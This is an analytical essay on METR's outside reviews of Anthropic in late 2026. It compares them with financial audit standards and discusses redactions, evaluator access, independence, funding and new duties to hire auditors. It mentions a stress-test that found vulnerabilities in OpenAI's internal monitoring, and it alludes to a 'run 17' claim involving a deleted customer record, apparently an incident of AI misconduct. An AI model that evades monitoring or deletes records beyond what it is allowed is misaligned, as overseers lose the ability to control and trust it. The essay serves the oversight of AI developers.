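METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion would be most useful on this evidence, but most readers can't see enough of it to judge for themselves.

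### The reviews against the audit standards

| | Misalignment review, October | Automated research review, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reperformed | nothing | none of the tests of unreleased models |
| Recalculated | nothing reported | the factor of 1.97 |
| Inspected | Anthropic's internal report | the private report, benchmark scores and training metrics |
| Asked | not part of the evidence | Anthropic's researchers |
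| Rested on Anthropic's word | the results of its tests and monitoring | that the scores and metrics were accurate and complete |
| A reader can check | METR's reasoning against the public report | the conclusions against the evidence left after redaction |

By these standards, the October review provides less than limited assurance. Even an accountant's review normally includes questions to the company, but Jurkovic and colleagues relied on one document written by the company. An auditor with only that kind of evidence would have to decline to give an opinion on the accounts. METR was open about how little its review had involved, and could still offer a best guess because it knows a good deal about AI models from its other work.

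In November METR inspected far more and questioned the people who had produced the numbers. The review mainly lacked direct evidence, because METR didn't run the unreleased models. Rerunning even a few benchmarks of METR's choice would have tested whether Anthropic's scores were accurate.

METR had more access in its November review than in its October one, but this improved METR's knowledge more than the public's ability to check METR. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but METR had seen little. In November, METR saw a great deal and could publish only part of it.

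### What evaluators may see and publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. METR's October review still used the older terms because METR had agreed to it before the announcement.

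| METR's work | Access | Anthropic's power over publication | What METR may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October review | the internal report | could block the review or redact any of it | reported that there were none |
| November assessment | scores, training metrics and interviews | could redact anything non-public | whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
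| Embedded team | company laptops, offices and internal tools | can't block publication, and can redact only within preset categories | what they are like, and whether they were justified |

The embedded team's terms come from Anthropic's announcement, which Sizov (2026) quotes for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The team has six people, with tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The preset categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models.

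Those categories matter more than the lost veto because a review can still look complete after a company removes the best evidence, whereas blocking the whole review attracts attention. METR can call a redaction unjustified, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, but METR must do this without revealing what was redacted. METR's approach to transparency, published in October, already included the right to disclose whether a company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

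METR has made similar statements in its work with other companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR declared that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted except what the report noted. OpenAI has given outside evaluators access for specific jobs. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose the period and could remove non-public information. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

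Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators who see all of it can publish their reasoned conclusions instead. This argument is convincing for dangerous details but weaker for commercial ones, because the public wants to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and that is also a trade secret.

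Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. She gives three reasons for openness: companies could copy each other's safety methods, scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. She admits that her own team fell short, since it described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't share its prompts or code.

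Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right model yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would have outsiders produce new evidence first. The auditing standard AS 1105 supports her point, since it assumes that a company presents its accounts under an agreed framework that defines what counts as a sale or a debt. There is no such framework for a "low" risk of catastrophe. Her objection doesn't apply to claims about particular events, such as the one about run 17, because people can agree on what a deleted customer record is. Auditors could check those claims now, even if claims about overall risk have to wait.

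A compromise based on the PCAOB's system is possible when a company won't publish its evidence. METR could keep working papers that meet AS 1215, and a second team under the same confidentiality terms could read them unredacted and say whether they support METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement of it.

### Independence and money

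An evaluator inside the company can collect evidence directly, which auditors rate highly, but may become too close to the people it is judging. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw.

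The point about authority is the strongest. METR was willing to call Anthropic's report inadequate even though Anthropic could have blocked the review, which is some evidence that METR's ties to the company don't prevent it from criticizing it. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could only complain, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Ordinary companies pay their auditors too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify Accenture, but those auditors, unlike Accenture in this role, have a regulator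 that sets standards for them and inspects their work.

Access and independence don't guarantee good evidence either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### New duties to hire auditors

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

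A duty to hire an auditor doesn't determine what evidence the auditor has to collect. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", which could cover anything from a full audit to a reading of one report. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. How an auditor should test those controls is a separate question. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Without such standards, a company could meet a bare requirement for an outside audit with a review as light as METR's in October, done by an auditor less candid about the review's limits.
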